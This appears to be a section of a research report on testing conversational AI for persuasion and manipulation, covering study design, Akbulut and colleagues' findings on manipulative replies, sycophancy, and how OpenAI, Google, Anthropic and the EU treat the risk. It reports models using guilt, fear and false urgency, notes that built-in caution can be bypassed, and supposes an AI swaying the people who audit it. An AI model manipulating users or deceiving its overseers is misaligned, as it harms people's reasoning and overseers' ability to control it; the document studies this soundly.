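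Two features of the design raise these numbers. With five comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. Reducing the risk to 1% for each comparison would raise the number of people needed to detect a 3-point difference from 700 to about 1,040 per group. The extra effect of having both information and interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting it takes twice as many people per group as detecting a simple difference of the same size. Detecting the 2 points in the example would take about 3,100 people per group, even without the stricter limit on false alarms. A developer with a smaller budget would do better to drop the generic text and test the other versions with enough people than to test all of them with 200 people each.

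Researchers can save some money by having each person discuss several subjects. With about 1,000 conversations per group, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated differences to within about 1.5 points.

### Outcomes beyond an immediate opinion

People can report a new belief straight after a conversation without having to act on it, so Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants a chance to act. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a civic group. In the finance studies they could put bonus money into the investment they had chosen, and in the health studies they could spend it on a trial of the supplement. The AI made people more willing to sign petitions and to invest than the cards did, but not clearly more willing to donate or to buy a supplement. A shift in belief is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will spend money.

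The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the team told participants so afterwards. Such deception protects participants from real losses, but those who suspect it have less reason to take the choice seriously. Donations to an existing charity, which Hackenburg and colleagues used, avoid this problem when the cause is harmless.

Tests should also measure how long the effects last, because the effects of political conversations have mostly faded within months. Researchers have to plan for this from the start. If 30% of participants do not return after a month, each group must begin with 1,000 people to have 700 left.

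Tests should measure accuracy as well as persuasion, because a model could otherwise improve its score by inventing evidence. Fact-checkers could count the false claims in each version, and a short quiz could measure whether participants left with more or fewer true beliefs. A developer that tracked only persuasion could not tell whether a model changed people's minds by explaining well or by misleading them.

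The most serious gap is in testing effects on vulnerable people. Ethics committees usually, and rightly, exclude anyone in a mental health crisis from studies that try to influence participants. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the subjects they did not test, along with highly personalised attempts to exploit vulnerable people. An average result can hide a much larger effect on vulnerable people.

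Researchers could study indirectly how easily people in crisis can be influenced by testing whether lonely or distressed volunteers are easier to persuade of something that would help them, such as joining a free walking group. If persuasion shifted these volunteers twice as much as other participants, developers would have reason to set stricter limits for everyone. Researchers can use simulated users in place of people in crisis to test whether safeguards work, but simulations are a poor way to measure how easily such people can be influenced, because plain models imitate even ordinary participants badly.

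### Capability and unprompted manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues measured both how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds, since a model that can manipulate when told to might never do so otherwise, and one that tries often might fail. They defined manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. In the policy studies, they had a language model check the AI's replies for eight signs of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and invented urgency.

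At least one sign of manipulation appeared in 30.3% of replies when the AI was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, but the two versions were equally effective on most measures. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, and attacks on other groups with more. These are only correlations, and they may not show what caused the change. For example, the AI may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

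The 8.8% figure doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people in everyday use, because even in that version the model had a hidden goal to win the person over. To test for unprompted manipulation, researchers would give the model an ordinary task in which manipulation might occur, such as helping a user who wants to cancel a subscription or end the chat, without mentioning persuasion. They would also need human participants, because the team found more signs of manipulation in conversations with simulated users than with real ones.

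The eight signs do not include flattery. A sycophantic chatbot that makes people more confident in a mistaken belief could therefore pass this test. It could also pass a capability test, because it has no goal to measure success against. Sycophancy needs a separate test that measures how a person's confidence changes when they talk to a model with no position to promote.

Testing a model as released gives only a lower bound on how persuasive a determined user could make it. Safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's built-in caution about medical advice limited its performance in the health studies, so a person who bypassed that caution might get a stronger result. Extra training can also make a model more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a small open model became at least as persuasive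 as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model chose among its draft replies.

### What companies and the European Union require

OpenAI was early to treat persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk. In the first, beta version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs how it tests for such risks, the company tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction, rating each from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion and tracks only biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is not among the areas marked for further research either, though one of those areas, long-range autonomy, covers AI that can carry out a long plan without human direction, including by tricking people when necessary.

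OpenAI says it handles persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures requires anyone to test how persuasive a new model is. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after a model neared the critical threshold for cybersecurity, so the treatment of persuasion may change.

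Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), and the 2026 version keeps it as an "exploratory" threshold (Google, 2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and if severe harm could reasonably follow. Google measures that harm against a world without generative AI, so static cards are a sensible control.

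This wording fits a conversation much better than a single message, but it does not prescribe a number of turns or require human participants. Google assesses new frontier models against its thresholds before their first release. It chooses the tests itself and has used live conversations. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the studies by Akbulut and colleagues as part of this work, and a representative told Axios that the new evaluations included human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

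Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, the blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that other labs' frameworks had no persuasion category either. By that account, Anthropic had studied persuasion but had set no threshold that would require testing for it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, covers harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the code and the Act define it mainly by its outcome. For instance, the Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Such a definition requires evidence of effects on people, but a developer could collect it after one message or after fifty.

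| Framework | Treatment of persuasion | Multi-turn test required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Outside the framework | No |
| Google, April 2026 | Exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation | Not explicitly, though the wording refers to interactions |
| Anthropic, as of 2025 | No category, according to thezvi | No |
| EU code of practice | Covers harmful manipulation, defined mainly by outcome | Not by the definition |

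### Whether persuasion is a severe risk

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria but does not explain which it fails. The last is the most obvious candidate, because opinions change gradually and the measured effects mostly fade. The risk is arguably new, since OpenAI counts a risk as new if the cost has fallen, and no campaign in 2021 could hold a personal conversation with each voter for a few cents. Shifts in opinion are easy to measure, but nobody knows how to convert them into deaths or dollars of damage.

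Google gives similar reasons for recommending relatively light protection against theft of a model that reaches its manipulation threshold. It argues that the harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself. Slow development does give journalists and opponents time to answer a public campaign, but they would find it much harder to answer millions of private conversations they cannot see.

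*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found virtually no difference, on average, between AI and human persuaders (a standardised effect of 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09). But results varied widely between studies, and the newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat champion debaters.

Thezvi objects more to the reasoning behind OpenAI's decision than to its reading of the evidence. He argues that a company that prepares only for dangers it can describe in detail will miss the others. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That would be reasonable if regulators could test unreleased models, but usually only the developer can.

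The best case for treating persuasion as a severe risk is that an AI might enable a disaster by talking one engineer into ignoring a warning, or one official into sharing a password. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a system with harmful aims could sway the people responsible for auditing it. We learn almost nothing about this risk from opinion experiments on thousands of members of the public. Testing for it requires trained staff who know that the AI may try to deceive them.

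The evidence does not support the claim that current models could cause harm on OpenAI's scale through mass persuasion, but that is a weak reason to stop measuring. Google's 2026 framework introduced a lower tier for capabilities that could do significant but not severe harm. Google has set this tier for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation. Setting it for manipulation would let the company act on a result from live conversations without first showing that thousands of people might die.
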